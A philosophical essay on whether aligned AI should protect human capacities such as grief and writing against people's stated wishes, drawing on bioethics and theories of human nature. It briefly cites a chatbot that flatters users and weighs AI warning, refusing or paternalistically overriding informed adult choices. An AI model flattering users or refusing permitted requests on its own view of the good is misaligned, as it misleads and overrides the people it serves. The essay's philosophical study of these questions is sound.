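# Should aligned AI protect human nature, even against what people say they want?

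## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the project of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human purposes or values. Most researchers in the field work on how to train a system so that it reliably does what its designers intend. A smaller group asks what the designers ought to intend. One of the harder questions is what an AI should do, if the training works, when people want to give up a human capacity or way of life. It could carry out their wishes, or it could act on a definite view of which capacities and ways of life are worth keeping, even when the people it serves disagree. Bioethicists debated much the same choice in the 2000s about drugs and genetic technologies, and many of the arguments now used on both sides come from that debate.

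### Choosing a target and hitting it

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of building values or principles into an AI system, so that it reliably acts on them, from the normative problem of which values or principles those should be, if any. An alignment target is the answer to the normative problem. It is what the system is meant to serve or respect, whatever techniques its developers use to achieve that. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users because its developers aimed for honesty and the training failed, which is a technical failure, or because they aimed for user approval and the training worked, which is a normative one.

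Whether AI should protect human nature is a normative question, but the technical methods used to build AI affect how it can be answered. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. Gabriel expects this to suit moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories based on rights or fixed limits. "Never help to remove the capacity for grief" is a fixed limit, so it may well be harder to train into a system than "keep the user satisfied".

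Preferences have a similar advantage. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, observe that social scientists already know how to measure preferences and that machine learning can extract them from data, whereas many moral notions are hard to measure. They add that this convenience doesn't show that preferences are the right target. They also think the right target may depend on how much a system can do. An assistant that affects only its owner can perhaps follow its owner's preferences, but a system with power over the whole human future should not depend on one person's whims.

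### Kinds of preference, and what could lie beyond them

Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to block short videos, then gets around the block and watches them for three hours. His stated preference, what he says he wants at the time, is to stay away from the videos. His revealed preference, what his behaviour suggests he wants, is to watch them. His informed preference is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, and his words and viewing history aren't enough to determine it.

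A good deal of machine learning works from choices. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers often assume that the probability of a person making choice *c* follows the rule

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the utility the person can expect from the choice and β measures how dependable a chooser she is. At β = 0 she picks at random; as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. The system observes her choices and works backwards to the utilities that would explain them. Nothing in the formula records how she came to want what she wants. That matters because some preferences are adaptive, formed by adjusting to poor options or to outside influence. Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen the case of people who have lived with deprivation for so long that they have stopped hoping for more. An AI that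 learned from their choices would learn to give them little.

Informed preferences fix some of this because they exclude errors of fact and reasoning, but they exclude little else. Gabriel points to David Hume's view that full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harm. On Hume's account, a person could sacrifice his health and friendships to spend his life counting the blades of grass in a field without making any mistake.

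Someone who accepts that result holds a preference-based view, on which an AI should serve people's preferences, either as stated or as corrected, and has no further standard of a good life to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such approaches as dominant in alignment, in both theory and practice. They reject these approaches and would instead align AI systems with norms suited to each system's role, such as that of a good assistant.

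A substantive conception of human nature is one kind of further standard. It names capacities or ways of life as central to being human and worth keeping. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Leon Kass (2003) includes natural procreation, finitude, the rise and fall of the life cycle, erotic longing, and the ways people live as teachers and learners, lovers and friends, parents and children. Such a list makes it possible to say which changes are losses without asking people what they want. The goal of supporting human flourishing does this only if someone specifies what flourishing is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI that actively supports flourishing, but it leaves users and communities to define the term and warns that anything else risks paternalism. It denies that this makes every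 preference as good as any other, but on whether losses can be identified without asking people what they want, it is closer to the preference-based view than to Kass.

A developer could also adopt a substantive conception without enforcing it, for example by building Kass's list into the advice an AI gives but still having the AI comply when the user insists. So whether the target should contain such a view is a separate question from whether the view should prevail when people disagree with it.

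### The enhancement debate

Enhancement means changing people to raise or add capacities, rather than to cure illness. Fisher (2021), in *Enhancing 'Human Nature'*, traces the distinction in bioethics back to a 1985 article on gene therapy, but the best-known exchanges took place roughly between 2001 and 2010. Bioconservatives held that using technology to alter human nature is wrong or should be tightly limited. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (published in German in 2001 and in English in 2003) that parents who design a child tie that child to intentions it can reject but never undo, so that it can no longer see itself as the "undivided author" of its life. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* replied that countless earlier decisions by other people already fix our bodies and minds. Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, wanted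 to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning the species. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, objected to a drive to mastery that leaves no room for appreciating talents and children as gifts. Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, liked Sandel's argument but thought it incomplete. He pointed out that smallpox and malaria are also given, and argued that to decide which gifts to keep, we need to know what in human nature is good, which we cannot learn from gratitude.

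The defenders of enhancement thought nobody had supplied that knowledge. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, counted murder, racism and dementia among nature's gifts and argued that people should reform themselves according to their own judgment, and that the law should intervene only when someone harms another. The philosopher John Harris went further. In *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, Levin (2024), a critic of transhumanism, cites him for the view that ceasing to be human is not in itself a problem, and cites Julian Savulescu for the view that it is irrational to settle for less than the greatest improvement available. Savulescu seems milder in his later work. Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, distinguish transhumanists, who welcome enhancement, from "bioliberals", who merely find most of the reasons for opposing it inadequate. They also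 concede that pursuing a narrow set of values too early could end in disaster.

### What changes when the technology is an AI

Writers in the older dispute mostly considered technologies one at a time. Sandel discussed muscles, memory, height and sex selection separately, and each had its own gatekeeper. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, approved growth hormone for healthy children whose projected adult height was in the lowest one per cent. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics urged readers to consider all these techniques together, but it expected society to deal with each one as it arrived.

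The same AI assistant can write a user's apologies, choose her route, settle her arguments and plan her children's schooling, and a more capable one could also design the drug or the gene edit. A single decision about the AI's target therefore replaces many separate decisions about separate products, and it affects a great many people. Laukkonen and colleagues put the users of standalone AI systems at more than a billion a month. In the earlier debate, Bostrom already counted AI and fully immersive virtual reality among the technologies in dispute, but he and his opponents mainly argued about what the law should permit. AI also raises the question of whether the tool itself should comply, warn or refuse when someone makes a request.

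AI also weakens a distinction Kass relied on. He worried most about interventions that act directly on the body and brain. Technologies that stay outside the body troubled him less, because people can in principle see how these tools affect them and stop using them. An AI assistant stays outside the body, but a person who relies on one can still lose an ability because she never has to use it, and she may not notice until she tries.

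### Three claims that are not in dispute

Almost everyone in these debates agrees that AI should not manipulate people. Laukkonen and colleagues list manipulation, including subliminal influence and deceptive persuasion, among the standard concerns of existing safety work. Someone who thinks AI should only satisfy people's preferences can object to manipulation as strongly as Kass would, because it corrupts the preferences the AI is meant to serve.

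Writers on this question also agree that AI should not harm children's development, but they disagree about what counts as harm. Even Bostrom, who would give parents wide freedom to choose enhancements, accepts rules that protect a future child from harmful genetic changes.

AI also should not let humanity die out. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that placed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Dale and Saad note that its signatories included employees of the leading AI companies and philosophers such as David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. Signing did not require a theory of human nature, so someone who shares Harris's view could have signed and still been content for human beings to gradually turn into something else.

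The dispute is about cases this agreement doesn't cover. In these cases, people want an AI's help with something that will make them or their children lose a capacity that others think is central to being human. Nobody has deceived them, and nobody will die.

### Letters, grief and simulation

In the letters case, a contented adult has an AI write every message to her friends and family. The messages are good and nobody complains, but she gradually loses the ability to write them herself. She never asked for that loss, which resulted from a few thousand small requests. Kass remarks that being able to use a calculator does not make him a knower of arithmetic. Similarly, one might say that she is no longer the one consoling her friends, although they still receive consolation.

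In the grief case, parents ask an AI, out of kindness, to design a change that will leave their children unable to grieve. Kass writes, "If one cannot grieve, one has not loved." If he is right, the parents are also asking, without realising it, for children who cannot love. They may answer that they want to remove only the pain and keep the love. Much then depends on whether children who cannot feel that pain can still love.

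In the simulation case, a community of well-informed adults votes to move permanently into a simulation, run by an AI, that will keep them content. Kass thought that no music lover would accept the pleasure of Mozart from a pill without hearing the music, but this community has voted to accept pleasure of that kind. Critics therefore cannot object by appealing to what people generally want. They have to argue that the members are wrong to want it, or that the members should not be allowed to have it even so.

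| | Letters | Grief | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | One adult | The parents | A community, by vote |
| Who undergoes the change | The same adult | Their children | The voters, including any who voted against |
| Is there a way back? | Probably, with practice | Doubtful | No; the move is for good |
| Is the choice informed? | About each message, not about the slow loss | Perhaps, for the parents; the children have no say | Yes |

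These differences affect how much an AI would have to presume to protect anyone. A warning might be enough for the letter writer, since she has never considered the loss. Stepping in for the children looks more like ordinary protection of third parties, provided the inability to grieve is a harm. Bostrom argued, about genetic choices in general, that technically advanced descendants could reverse whatever they disliked. That is less reassuring here, because people who had never grieved might see nothing to restore. The simulation case is the hardest for anyone who favours protection. Its voters are adults who know the facts and are choosing for themselves, so stopping them would be hard paternalism, which means interfering with a person's informed and free choice for that person's own good.

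There are four main arguments for protecting human capacities in cases like these. The first appeals to human nature. In its perfectionist form, it holds that a good life consists in developing certain capacities, whether or not the person living it wants to. The second appeals to dignity, a worth that other people may not trade away and that, on some accounts, even the person who has it may not. The third, more conservative argument appeals to attachment to what exists, the idea that we have reason to keep valuable things already in the world even when something as good or better could replace them. The fourth appeals to informed preference and stays within the preference-based view. It holds that people would choose to keep these capacities if they knew the facts and reasoned well.

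## What "human nature" could mean

Anyone who wants an AI to protect human nature has to decide what human nature includes. Kass's list includes finitude and erotic longing, but he gave no rule for deciding what belongs on it. Philosophers have proposed several such rules. Human nature might be an essence that makes a creature human, a statistical profile of the species, the set of common traits that evolution explains, or a form of life that provides a standard for judging individuals. Each rule produces a different list and has different implications for people who lack something on it.

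### An essence that all and only humans share

*A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008) describes the essentialist definition, on which human nature is the set of properties that are each necessary and together sufficient for being human. The definition is modeled on chemistry, where any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, and the 79 protons also explain why gold is yellow.

Philosophers have proposed reason, morality, humour and the knowledge of death as what distinguishes humans. Descartes chose language, arguing in 1637 that nobody could conceive of a machine that arranged words to give meaningful answers to whatever people said in its presence. Chatbots now do this, so language in Descartes's sense no longer belongs only to humans.

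The best-known candidate is the "rational animal", which people usually trace to Aristotle. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Human Nature* gives a more complicated history. Aristotle did not look for a single property that separates humans from other species. His zoological works list many distinguishing marks, including blinking, hair on both eyelids and fleshy buttocks. He also held that humans develop towards a mature form and ought to reach it. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted the phrase "rational animal" but emphasised "rational". He saw humans as rational substances with bodies, whose rationality places them in the wider category of persons, along with angels and God.

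A developer who wrote an alignment target from this definition would include only reason and whatever reason needs, such as deliberation and language, leaving out ageing and grief. The target might not even favour humans. The encyclopedia entry lists synthetic agents as possible members of the wider kind of rational beings, so an AI that protected rational nature as such could let rational machines replace people without breaking its rule.

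If this view makes actual reasoning necessary for being human, it implies that newborns and people with severe dementia are not human. Thomists avoid this by holding that such people have a rational nature even while they can't exercise it. They therefore count as human, but this leaves an AI with very little to protect. The woman in the letters case keeps her nature however many skills she loses, and so do the children who can't grieve. A Thomist could answer that they still fall short of the mature form their nature is directed toward. That may be so, but this answer relies on an ideal of the developed human being, not on a test for who counts as human.

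### Hull's argument against essences

David Hull, a philosopher of biology, published what became the standard objection to essences in 1986. It goes roughly like this:

1. A species is a historical lineage, one stretch of the evolutionary tree. Organisms belong to it by descent, whatever properties they have.
2. Members of a species normally vary. Mutation and recombination keep producing differences, and without differences a species could not evolve.
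3. So traits that all members of a species have, and no other organisms have, are rare. Where they exist, they are temporary and could have been otherwise.
4. A human nature in the traditional sense would consist of traits that every human must have and that only humans have.
5. Therefore humans have no nature in the traditional sense.

The premise about lineages came from Hull's earlier *A Matter of Individuality*, which argued that species can play their part in evolution only if they are historical entities, with a location in space and time. Gold, by contrast, could form anywhere. A creature that evolved on another planet would not be human, even if it resembled us in every detail. A child who never learns to speak is human because her parents are. Hull allowed that an organism built by scientists might also count, if it had offspring with ordinary humans. By this test the children in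 the grief case are human, and their descendants would remain so after any number of further edits, at least until they split off as a separate species. The test gives us no way to identify anything as a loss.

Given the premises about variation, it is hard to find a trait that all humans have and other animals lack. Traits that all living humans share, such as having cells, are also found in other animals, and some humans lack the traits that only humans have, such as the ability to reason about mathematics. Genes don't provide a universal and distinctive trait either. According to the *Human Nature* entry, humans don't all have to share any genetic property, and people who share a trait often owe it to different networks of genes.

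Hull also considered a fallback definition, on which an organism is human if it has enough of the traits on a list but needs no particular one. He objected that taxonomists had already tried to define species by clusters of traits. If they looked only at which traits occur together, they could divide organisms into species in indefinitely many ways.

Stotz and Griffiths, in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, report that almost all authors now accept that no fixed, inner essence defines the human species. Some philosophers still resist this view, including Devitt (2023), who defends essences that are partly intrinsic to organisms and that evolve over time. Protecting an essence that evolves would be awkward, since somebody would have to choose which stage of it to keep.

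### What is typical of the species

Hull's argument leaves room for a looser idea. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama defined human nature as the sum of the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and that arise from genes rather than from the environment. He meant "typical" statistically: a typical trait lies near the middle of the human range. It can therefore belong to human nature although some people lack it and some animals have it. (To ground human dignity he appealed to something further, which he called Factor X.)

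His opponents sometimes define the term in much the same way. Groll and Lott's *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?* discusses the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who sees nothing wrong in principle with changing the bad parts of our nature. Buchanan counts a trait as part of human nature if most mature humans have it, education and training can't easily remove it, and it does much to explain widespread behaviour and the differences between humans and other animals.

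A developer working from Fukuyama's definition would list many traits, including walking on two legs, language, attachment to children, grief, ageing and probably a good deal of aggression. Literacy would be left out because the definition requires a trait to come from genes. Nearly nine in ten adults can now read, so reading is typical, but writing is only about five thousand years old and everyone has to learn it. Digesting milk in adulthood has a genetic basis, but it would be left out because only about a third of the world's adults do it well. In parts of northern Europe nearly everyone does, so a developer who counted only northern Europeans would include it.

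Fukuyama's requirement about genes is less clear than it looks. A child learns a language only if other people speak or sign to her, so language arises from genes and environment together. A strict reading of his definition would exclude language. He obviously didn't want that, but anyone who reads it more loosely has to explain why it includes language but not literacy, when both depend on evolved brains and on teaching or example.

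This meaning of "human nature" has reasonably acceptable implications for people who lack a typical trait. It implies only that someone deaf from birth is unusual, as a very tall person is.

The profile's main problem as an alignment target is that it changes when people do. Suppose most parents chose the edit in the grief case. After a few generations, the inability to grieve would be typical of the species and would arise from genes. An AI instructed to protect typical human traits would then have to protect that inability. Developers could avoid this by fixing the profile at a date, but the definition gives them no reason to prefer one date to another, and the choice matters. The *Human Nature* entry puts the origin of our species at around 150,000 years ago and adds that many psychological traits now widespread were probably missing in most humans for the first two thirds of that time.

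### Traits that evolution made common

Machery agrees with Hull about essences and offers a replacement, the nomological notion. On this notion, a trait belongs to human nature if humans tend to have it because of how their species evolved. His examples are walking on two legs, fear at unexpected noises, the capacity to speak, and care for children by both parents. No one needs any of these traits to be human, other animals may have them too, and they can change. Aristotle thought that a shared nature explains why so many generalisations about humans hold. For Machery, having a nature just means that many such generalisations hold.

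The evolutionary condition excludes traits that are common for other reasons. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but people learn this from experience. A critic could object that they couldn't learn it without an evolved sense of touch, so evolution contributes to this belief too, as it does to every common trait. Machery answers that the trait itself must have an evolutionary history, as a modification of some older trait. Human shame probably meets this condition because it probably developed from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and great apes, while the belief about water didn't develop from an earlier one.

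Machery also responds to the complaint that this is a "Canada Dry" notion, after an advertisement for a ginger ale that looks and tastes like alcohol but isn't. He concedes that the notion doesn't define humans, separate them from other animals, or settle what a normal human looks like. But he argues that it is still useful to science, because placing a trait in human nature rules out certain explanations of it, such as that people have it only because their culture taught them. That is a fair defence of the notion for psychology, but it won't reassure someone who hoped to learn from human nature what an AI should protect.

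Machery counts only traits that most humans share as part of human nature, so he leaves out any that are distinctive of one sex. The philosopher Tim Lewens found this arbitrary and noted that scientists who study the evolution of behaviour include such traits. In reply, Machery admitted that his original reason, that a notion covering only similarities is useful, was not a strong one. His better argument is that if the distinctive traits of men and women count, so should those of regional populations, and then those of families, until human nature includes nearly everything. Lewens agrees that such an inclusive notion would be useless.

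Lewens also doubted the distinction between evolution and learning, as does Maria Kronfeldner, whose 2018 book the *Human Nature* entry cites on this point. Adult milk digestion shows why the two are hard to separate. After people took up dairying, a cultural practice, natural selection in dairying populations favoured adults who could digest milk. Machery allows for such mixed histories, because he requires only that biological evolution be part of the explanation. On his account, digesting milk is not part of human nature because most adults can't do it, but it would become part of human nature if the gene spread far enough. Conversely, he thinks dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when skin colour began to vary.

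Kronfeldner also worries, as do several writers on disability, that people have often used the idea of a normal human to exclude and oppress others. Machery's wording gives little support to that use. He writes that "there is nothing wrong in not having the properties" that make up human nature, so a person deaf from birth merely lacks a common evolved trait. Developers could still do harm through careless wording. If a target listed speech instead of language, it would omit the sign languages that many deaf people use every day.

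In the letters case, this notion protects less than one might expect. Writing to friends is a cultural skill, so losing it wouldn't count as a loss of human nature unless the underlying capacity for language was also damaged. Grief probably is part of human nature, since it may have developed from the distress at separation that other social animals also show. But this doesn't tell the parents whether grief would be safe to remove. Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, points out that Machery groups traits that spread because they were useful with traits that spread by chance. A trait that spread by chance might be easy to do without, whereas other capacities might depend on one that natural selection favoured.

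Ramsey accepts Lewens's criticisms of Machery but thinks a better notion of human nature, based on how traits cluster over the course of human lives, could inform decisions about enhancement. Lewens is more pessimistic and would prefer that people stopped mentioning human nature in these debates. Stotz and Paul Griffiths keep the term but widen it. They describe what humans are like in all their variety and explain it by the whole system of genes and surroundings in which people develop. Their description includes deaf people as much as hearing people. But an AI assistant that children grew up with would also become part of that system, and so part of human nature, which would make the letters case one more way of being human.

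### The human life form

In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) imagines a biologist who discovers a new species, the umbrella jelly. She writes that it has 144 tentacles, though perhaps most of the jellies on the reef have lost a few. She also writes that the egg develops into a polyp and then into an adult, though nearly all the eggs die. Thompson calls such sentences natural historical judgments. They describe how a kind of creature lives rather than an average, and they can be true even if few individuals match the description. "Humans have 32 teeth" is true in the same way, although many adults have fewer because they have lost some or never grew their wisdom teeth.

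In this sense, human nature is what the complete system of true judgments of this sort describes. Unlike a statistical profile, it lets us judge that an individual has a defect. If the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and this one has 143, then this one is missing a tentacle. Thompson treats the human form as a contingent product of evolution on this planet, and he agrees that exact copies of us from elsewhere would not be human, so he isn't reviving the essence that Hull attacked. Groll and Lott, who build on his work, add that life forms change through selection, mutation and drift.

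Thompson argues that we can't describe a living thing without assuming a life form. When an amoeba divides, it reproduces. When a cell in a human body divides similarly, the human does not reproduce. Nobody could tell these apart by looking only at the dividing cell. Groll and Lott use the same reasoning against Buchanan, whose definition of human nature refers to "mature" humans. They argue that maturity isn't a matter of age or of what usually happens. Only a few of the thousands of mayflies that hatch reach adulthood, for example. Birds around Chernobyl have smaller brains than other birds. If the same radiation covered the earth, small brains would be the norm, but we would still call the birds stunted. So anyone who counts the traits of mature humans already has some idea of how a human life is supposed to go.

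Lewens objected that all this shows how people think about living things, not how living things are. The *Human Nature* entry raises a similar worry, that Thompson may be describing folk biology, the same habit that leads people to attribute essences to races and genders. Groll and Lott reply that biologists would have nothing to study if they couldn't pick out eating, breathing and growing, which already requires the idea of a life form. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that we rely on some picture of human development, which can be quite rough. A biologist counting teeth, for example, has to tell adults from children but doesn't need to know whether grief or ageing belongs to the human form. An alignment target needs a more detailed picture.

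The idea of a human life form appeals to people who want to protect human capacities. If an edit left most children unable to grieve, they could still say that those children were missing something. But they would first have to show that grief belongs to the human life form, and Groll and Lott don't settle whether it does. They note that a deer's skin is easy to pierce only as a side effect of being flexible, and that a deer with skin both flexible and tough would be a better deer. Grief may be different, because the openness that makes love possible also exposes people to loss. They think that whether grief is part of human life in its own right depends on one's fuller account of what humans are. Ageing, similarly, could be a stage of life, as Kass believes, or a side effect like the deer's easily pierced skin.

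Whether aggression counts as part of the human form can depend on how it is described. Groll and Lott exclude bias against outsiders, however common it is, because to call an attitude a bias is already to call it a failure of judgment. By the same reasoning, "unprovoked violence" would be excluded and "readiness to defend one's children" probably included, though both may draw on the same evolved tendency. Whoever chooses the description therefore decides whether the tendency is included. Thompson comes close to admitting this. He writes that we can judge which practical thoughts are characteristic of humans only by applying our own basic judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason, and that those judgments come from each person's upbringing and reflection. A developer who consulted the human life form for guidance would therefore largely get back the views she started with.

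The life-form notion also has the harshest implications for people who lack a listed trait. If hearing is one of the traits, then someone deaf from birth has a defect in the same sense as a tiger with three legs. Many deaf people reject that description, which raises the question of who is entitled to set the standard.

### What is left for a developer to use

| | Essence (reason) | Typical traits (Fukuyama) | Common evolved traits (Machery) | Life form (Thompson) |
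|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | In, as part of reason | In, on a loose reading | In | In |
| Adult milk digestion | Out | Out worldwide | Out | Out; lacking it is no defect |
| Literacy | Out | Out; people learn it | Out; cultural | Unclear; perhaps as one form of learning from others |
| Deafness from birth | No bearing on reason | Unusual | Unusual, and nothing wrong with it | A defect |
| Aggression | Out | In, where genetic | In, apart from differences between the sexes | Depends on the description |
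| Ageing | Out | In | In, even as a by-product | Disputed |

Machery's notion has the best scientific support of these, and its critics mostly dispute its boundaries and usefulness, not whether humans share evolved traits. An AI given a description of this kind could tell the parents in the grief case that nearly all humans have been able to grieve, that the capacity is probably very old, and that nobody knows what else would change without it. The parents ought to hear this. But the same description includes aggression and ageing, which many people would be glad to be rid of, and it gives no reason to keep grief but not those traits. In the simulation case, the description might not show any loss, because the voters could keep every evolved capacity on the list and never have occasion to use most of them.

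## Does human nature settle what is good for us?

A description of human nature doesn't tell anyone which parts of it are worth keeping. Perfectionists claim to supply the missing step. In the oldest form of their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) attributes to writers as different as Aristotle and Marx, developing human nature is good for people in itself, whether or not they want or enjoy it. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

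1. Human beings have capacities that are characteristic of their kind.
2. A living thing does well by developing and exercising the capacities characteristic of its kind.
3. So a person who loses one of these capacities is worse off in that respect, even if she is content.
4. An AI that serves people's good should help to keep them from becoming worse off.
5. So an AI that serves people's good should protect these capacities.

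The first two premises are roughly what Gilabert calls traditional perfectionism about well-being in *Perfectionism and Dignity*. If the argument works, an AI has a reason to protect the letter writer's ability that doesn't depend on anything she wants.

The words "in that respect" matter because she might spend the time she saves learning the cello and be better off on the whole. The third step also needs more than the second premise provides. Exercising a capacity could be good for people without its decline being bad for them, just as someone who never takes up the cello misses something but isn't harmed. Fletcher, in *Perfectionist theories of well-being*, suggests that perfectionists who also call the decline bad rely on something that the human essence doesn't explain.

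### Aristotle, Hurka and Foot

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked whether human beings have a function, as flute players, carpenters, eyes and hands do. He ruled out nutrition and growth because we share them with plants, and perception because we share it with horses, oxen and other animals. That left activity guided by reason. He reasoned that just as a good flute player plays well, a good human being reasons and acts on reason well. He concluded that happiness is doing this over a complete life.

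A flute player has a function because people want to hear flutes, and an eye has one because the rest of the body needs it, but it isn't obvious that anything gives a whole human being a function. Aristotle's defenders answer that he used "function" to mean only the activity a thing's life is organised around. But he also looked for what only humans do, which is a poor guide to what is worth doing. Bernard Williams remarked in 1972 that on this principle people might as well devote themselves to making fire or killing things for fun.

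Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) drops the demand for uniqueness. Hurka looks for the properties that a human being could not exist without. Many of these are trivial, such as occupying space, so he counts only those that depend on being a living thing. A corpse still occupies space, but it doesn't digest or make plans. In his view, having a body whose organs work together and being rational both pass this test. He divides rationality into a theoretical side, forming beliefs, and a practical side, forming and carrying out aims. He holds that the further a person develops these properties, the more excellent her life is.

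Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), used Thompson's idea of a life form to start from the way each species lives. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective too, however well it does for itself. For plants and animals, the standard ultimately depends on survival and reproduction. Foot thought the human good was wider than that. People need language, and enough imagination to follow stories, join in songs and laugh at jokes. A community without these might survive and have children, but she would still call its members deprived.

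### Cruelty and the choice of an essence

Cruelty is common and probably has innate roots, and nobody proposes that an AI should protect it. Hurka can exclude it because someone incapable of cruelty would still be human, but the same is true of grief, so his test excludes grief too. He also rejects the traditional view that perfecting oneself necessarily involves treating other people well. On his account, carefully planning a cruel act could exercise practical reason as fully as planning a rescue.

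Foot would compare the cruel person to the wolf that doesn't hunt. Groll and Lott defend this kind of answer with an invented example in which nine in ten adults have a heart defect that makes them nap every afternoon. Napping would be typical of humans but not part of the human form, because it would result from a defect. The example is convincing because doctors know what a heart is for. But human communities have always contained raiders and cheats alongside people who cooperate, and somebody has to judge which of them shows how humans live when things go well.

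Reasoning doesn't clearly pass Hurka's test either, since newborns and people with advanced dementia are human but may be unable to reason. A perfectionist could consider only mature, healthy adults, but then she would have to explain why grief, which nearly all of them can feel, isn't also essential. In *Essence and perfection* (1999), Philip Kitcher accused Hurka of defining the human essence to fit the values he wanted. Kitcher thought an objective theory of this kind should begin with facts about human beings, described without value judgements, and use them to explain why some lives are better than others. But an essence picked out by the facts alone will include things that nobody values, and if the theorist adjusts the definition to exclude them, he is using his values to define the essence and can't then use the essence to explain those values.

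Perfectionists can reply that everyone tests ethical theories against their firmest judgements, and that we would still learn something from a definition that brought many such judgements under one short principle, even if its author had adjusted it to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Dale Dorsey as doubting that any account of human nature does this well. But even if one did, the reply would only help with people who already shared those judgements, and the voters in the simulation case don't. If an AI told them that contentment was not enough because human nature consists in reasoning, it would be relying on a definition that philosophers had shaped to fit judgements the voters reject.

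### Being a good human and being well off

The second premise also has to connect being a good example of one's kind with being well off. Even if a mayfly is a perfect specimen, we can still ask whether its life is good for it.

Groll and Lott answer by looking at what benefits living things. Sunshine is good for a cactus, a mountain stream for a salmon and mother's milk for a human infant. Each helps the organism do what its kind characteristically does. Groll and Lott infer that living well as a member of its kind must itself be good for the organism, since otherwise it would be hard to see why the sunshine or the milk was a benefit.

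Groll and Lott test this on a tiger in a zoo. Its keepers bring it meat, which is safer and easier than hunting, so the tiger seems to benefit from something that isn't part of a tiger's natural life. They point out that the meat is good for it only because of how tigers digest food. They also think the tiger loses something real by not hunting, and mention the common belief that well-fed but inactive animals do badly.

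The letter writer is a little like this tiger. She still has contact with her friends but no longer does the writing that used to produce it. The comparison gives the perfectionist only limited support, though, because caged tigers often pace and show distress, which is enough to explain why inactivity is bad for them. The letter writer is content. A closer match would be a tiger that was perfectly happy never to hunt, and people are likely to disagree about whether that tiger is missing anything. The cactus example doesn't settle the question either. A cactus has no feelings or wishes, so living as cactuses live is the only thing that could count as its good. A person also has feelings and wishes, which are what count according to hedonists and preference theorists respectively.

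### Changing the nature instead

In *Human nature and enhancement*, Buchanan (2008) holds that even destroying human nature would not be wrong in itself. He sees no reason to think that removing some of its bad characteristics would endanger the good ones so much that we must not try. He also rejects the worry that people who changed their nature would lose their standard for judging what is good. We already find fault with parts of human nature, so we must have a conception of the good to judge it by.

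In a later book, which Groll and Lott quote, Buchanan compares human nature to a canvas. A painter has to fit the picture to the canvas, so the canvas limits how good the picture can be. That limit gives the painter no reason to keep or replace the canvas. Our nature likewise limits which goods are feasible for us, but that nature is not in itself a reason against change. If Buchanan is right, somebody who wants an AI to refuse the parents in the grief case has to show that grief is valuable, or that removing it would damage something else valuable, because the fact that grief is human isn't enough reason to keep it.

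Groll and Lott think Buchanan overlooks the human life form. He describes human nature as a mixture of good and bad traits, but he means traits that are common among humans, and they agree that a trait's being common is no reason to keep it. The human form, as they understand it, excludes defects, so we have some reason to preserve whatever belongs to it. Their view still leaves a fair amount of room for enhancement. A tiger that could run at 150 miles an hour would hunt better and so live better as a tiger, and they allow that sharper eyesight, or even the ability to fly, might be good for humans in the same way. But they don't say what the human form contains, and until someone does, their disagreement with Buchanan has few practical consequences.

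A deep enough change raises a problem for the third step. Groll and Lott imagine tigers altered so thoroughly that they can do philosophy, and call the altered animals "phigers". Philosophy would not benefit tigers as they are now, and phigers would no longer be tigers, so it makes no sense to ask whether becoming a phiger would be good for a tiger. Groll and Lott conclude that nobody can justify radically enhancing human beings on the ground that it would be good for us. But by the same reasoning, nobody could call the resulting creatures badly off by the human standard. Groll and Lott also accept that the human form could change dramatically through a long series of small steps that each left it mostly intact.

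*Human Nature and the Transhuman* (Goldin, 2026) discusses a test for when a change becomes radical. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement radical if it leads people to reject the way they used to value their experiences and activities. His example is the pod people in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who are very capable but whose values are so alien that we couldn't wish to become like them. Goldin objects that growing up and religious conversion also change what people value. He thinks we still need some understanding of human nature to explain why growing up is different from becoming a pod person.

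### Nussbaum's list

Martha Nussbaum agrees with Buchanan that we can't derive what to value from human nature, but she still lists capacities to protect. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) imagines a child whose upbringing has kept her capacity for cruelty from developing. We wouldn't call the child deformed, even if we thought the capacity was innate. We also wouldn't pity a child who had never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. In her view, an account of human nature can describe our possibilities and difficulties, but we need ethical argument to choose among them.

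She chooses ten "central capabilities":

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including being able to love and to grieve
- practical reason, or being able to form a conception of the good and plan one's life
- affiliation, or being able to live with others, show concern for them and imagine their situation
- living in relation to other species and the natural world
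- play
- control over one's political and material environment

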